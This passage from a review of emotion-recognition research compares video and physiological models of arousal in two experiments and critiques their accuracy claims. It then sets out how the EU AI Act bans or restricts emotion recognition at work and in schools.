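| Waiting to sing | 84 | 77 | 70 | 79 | 53 | 78 |
| Moral dilemma | 81 | 75 | 49 | 74 | 62 | 64 |
| Frightening clip | 71 | 68 | 64 | 70 | 58 | 70 |
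| Timed test and its calm version | 72 | 67 | 53 | 65 | 62 | 60 |
| Waiting to sing and its calm version | 74 | 67 | 70 | 74 | 61 | 66 |
| Moral dilemma and its calm version | 64 | 61 | 51 | 66 | 68 | 60 |
| Stressful conditions only | 70 | 68 | 55 | 63 | 60 | 54 |
| All eight conditions | 64 | 61 | 62 | 60 | 59 | 55 |

Video alone was almost as accurate as video combined with physiology, especially in the general models. With all eight conditions together, adding heart and skin data raised accuracy for arousal only from 61% to 64%. The results matched neither of Bruin and colleagues' expectations, that physiology would be better for arousal and that video would be better for valence. In four conditions (the timed test, the wait to sing, the moral dilemma and the frightening clip), video predicted arousal better than physiology did, and physiology predicted valence better, although some of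 the differences were small.

The high accuracy figures for single conditions are probably overestimates. Each single-condition model had one rating from each of 44 people but 109 features to choose from. Even if none of the features were related to arousal, about five would differ significantly between people with high and low ratings by chance. The researchers also chose the features and settings using the same 44 people on whom they reported accuracy. The general models had up to eight times as many ratings, so they were less likely to fit chance patterns, which may explain part of the drop from 84% to 64%.

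The general models have a different weakness, because they could partly succeed by recognising the task. During the relaxing film and the calm version of the timed test, fewer than ten of the 49 people reported high arousal. A model could recognise these two conditions, for instance from where people looked, and if it always predicted low arousal in them, it would be right at least 82% of the time. If it guessed at random in the other six conditions, it would be right about 58% of the time overall, not far below the 61% for video. Bruin and colleagues did not give the models the names of the tasks, but a model could identify a speech from a moving mouth alone.

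The researchers also trained and tested the general models on the same tasks, so the models' accuracy doesn't show how well they would work in a new situation. Training on two tasks and testing on the third would have shown this.

Bruin and colleagues reserved five people's data for a final test. The model for all eight conditions, using video and physiology, classified arousal correctly in 68% of cases, and the model for the stressful conditions did so in 85%. No single-condition model classified arousal better than chance. The researchers acknowledge that five people are too few to confirm or refute the earlier figures.

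### Why the experienced observers did no better than chance

Bruin and colleagues also asked three psychologists who select job applicants to rate the participants' arousal and valence from silent ten-second clips. The psychologists' arousal ratings matched the participants' own high or low ratings in 48% of cases over the three tasks, no better than chance. Their valence ratings matched in 56% of cases, slightly above chance.

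This is a direct comparison of perceived and felt arousal, and the two did not match. But the psychologists also agreed poorly with each other (a kappa of 0.27 for arousal), so the clips did not give a clear impression of arousal. The comparison with the models is also uneven, because the models used the whole recording, often several minutes long, and learned from the participants' ratings. The psychologists saw only the first moments of each task and had no examples of what a participant would rate as a 6.

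To check whether the psychologists had judged arousal correctly and the participants had misjudged their own, Bruin and colleagues compared both sets of ratings with questionnaires on stress, resilience and neuroticism. People who reported more stress in their lives also rated their own arousal higher during the tasks, while the psychologists' ratings were unrelated to any of the questionnaires. This supports the participants' ratings only weakly, because someone who tends to choose high numbers will do so on both a questionnaire and a rating scale.

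### How both experiments can be right

The driving experiment by van Elburg and colleagues used an existing network for detecting particular emotions, whereas Bruin and colleagues trained their models to predict the target ratings. These models could use a turned head or a fixed gaze, which the six emotion categories don't cover. Bruin and colleagues also used a minute or more of behaviour for each prediction, while van Elburg and colleagues looked for a reaction to a brief event. A passenger alone in a simulator also has no reason to communicate anything, unlike someone who expects an expert to watch the recording.

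The two experiments also set different standards for success. Suppose that 9 out of 24 people show their arousal in their faces, as many as reacted visibly in the driving experiment. If a model is right 80% of the time for those nine and guesses for the other 15, its overall accuracy is

(9 × 80% + 15 × 50%) / 24 = 61%

This equals the video model's accuracy for all eight conditions. Bruin and colleagues could reasonably call such a result better than chance, and van Elburg and colleagues could reasonably say that the face gives no information about most passengers. A car that must detect fear in its own passenger has to meet van Elburg and colleagues' stricter standard.

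Both experiments provide evidence about comfort and felt arousal. Neither correlated a facial arousal score with skin conductance over time, so they do not replace the within-person comparisons made with films.

### The EU's rules on emotion recognition

Bruin and colleagues suggest using such models to select applicants for high-risk jobs, a kind of use that the European Union's AI Act now restricts. The version of the Act published by the Council of the European Union defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. It lists excitement as an example of an emotion but excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue. It also excludes detecting an obvious smile or frown, unless someone uses it to infer an emotion.

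The Act's definition does not mention arousal, so the purpose of a facial arousal score is likely to affect whether the definition covers it. A system that uses drooping eyelids to warn a tired driver would fall outside the definition, but one that uses the same camera to infer that the driver is agitated would probably fall within it.

The Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. According to the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), all other uses count as high-risk and must meet mandatory requirements. A school therefore could not use a facial arousal score to monitor pupils' engagement, but a company could use one to test advertisements on consumers. Some organisations and individuals asked the Commission to extend the ban to areas such as migration. The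 Commission saw no immediate need, citing a lack of evidence that the high-risk rules would be insufficient, but will consider the question further.

The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed the high-risk requirements for emotion recognition from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems on the market by then must comply only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

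The European Commission's online text of *Article 50* requires anyone who uses an emotion recognition system professionally to inform the people exposed to it, at the latest when they are first exposed. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026, with an exception for some criminal investigations. The Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that the duty also covers software that analyses recordings afterwards, and that users do not have to state the system's purpose. The Act exempts systems developed solely for scientific research, but this exemption does not automatically cover a commercial program used by a university.

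### Which of the EU's concerns the evidence supports

The European Commission's online text of *Recital 44* gives the official reasons for the ban, which include "the limited reliability, the lack of specificity and the limited generalisability" of emotion recognition. The evidence on arousal most clearly supports the concern about specificity. Facial scores rose with unpleasantness and amusement as well as arousal, and smiles of relief in the simulator would have raised them too. Skin conductance is not specific either. Van Elburg and colleagues note that it responds to motion sickness and workload as well as to feeling unsafe.

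Averages over dozens of viewers can be highly repeatable, so reliability is much less of a concern for a company comparing advertisements than for a teacher or employer who wants to follow one person from moment to moment. The ban covers schools and workplaces.

There is also good reason to doubt that the scores generalise. The action units that predicted felt arousal differed between film experiments, and the models of Bruin and colleagues were less accurate when they covered several tasks, although small samples probably exaggerated the difference. The recital states that expressions vary considerably between cultures, which may well be true of expressions of arousal, but none of these experiments compared cultures.

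The recital also warns of discriminatory outcomes. Skin tone was one reason the software could not read some faces in the driving simulator, though van Elburg and colleagues do not say how many people this affected. This is an example of unequal performance, but it is not yet evidence of biased arousal scores.

The recital also supports the ban on grounds that do not depend on accuracy, citing the imbalance of power at work and in education and the intrusive nature of the technology. An employee may be unable to refuse a camera that measures arousal, and a more accurate score could make the monitoring more intrusive.
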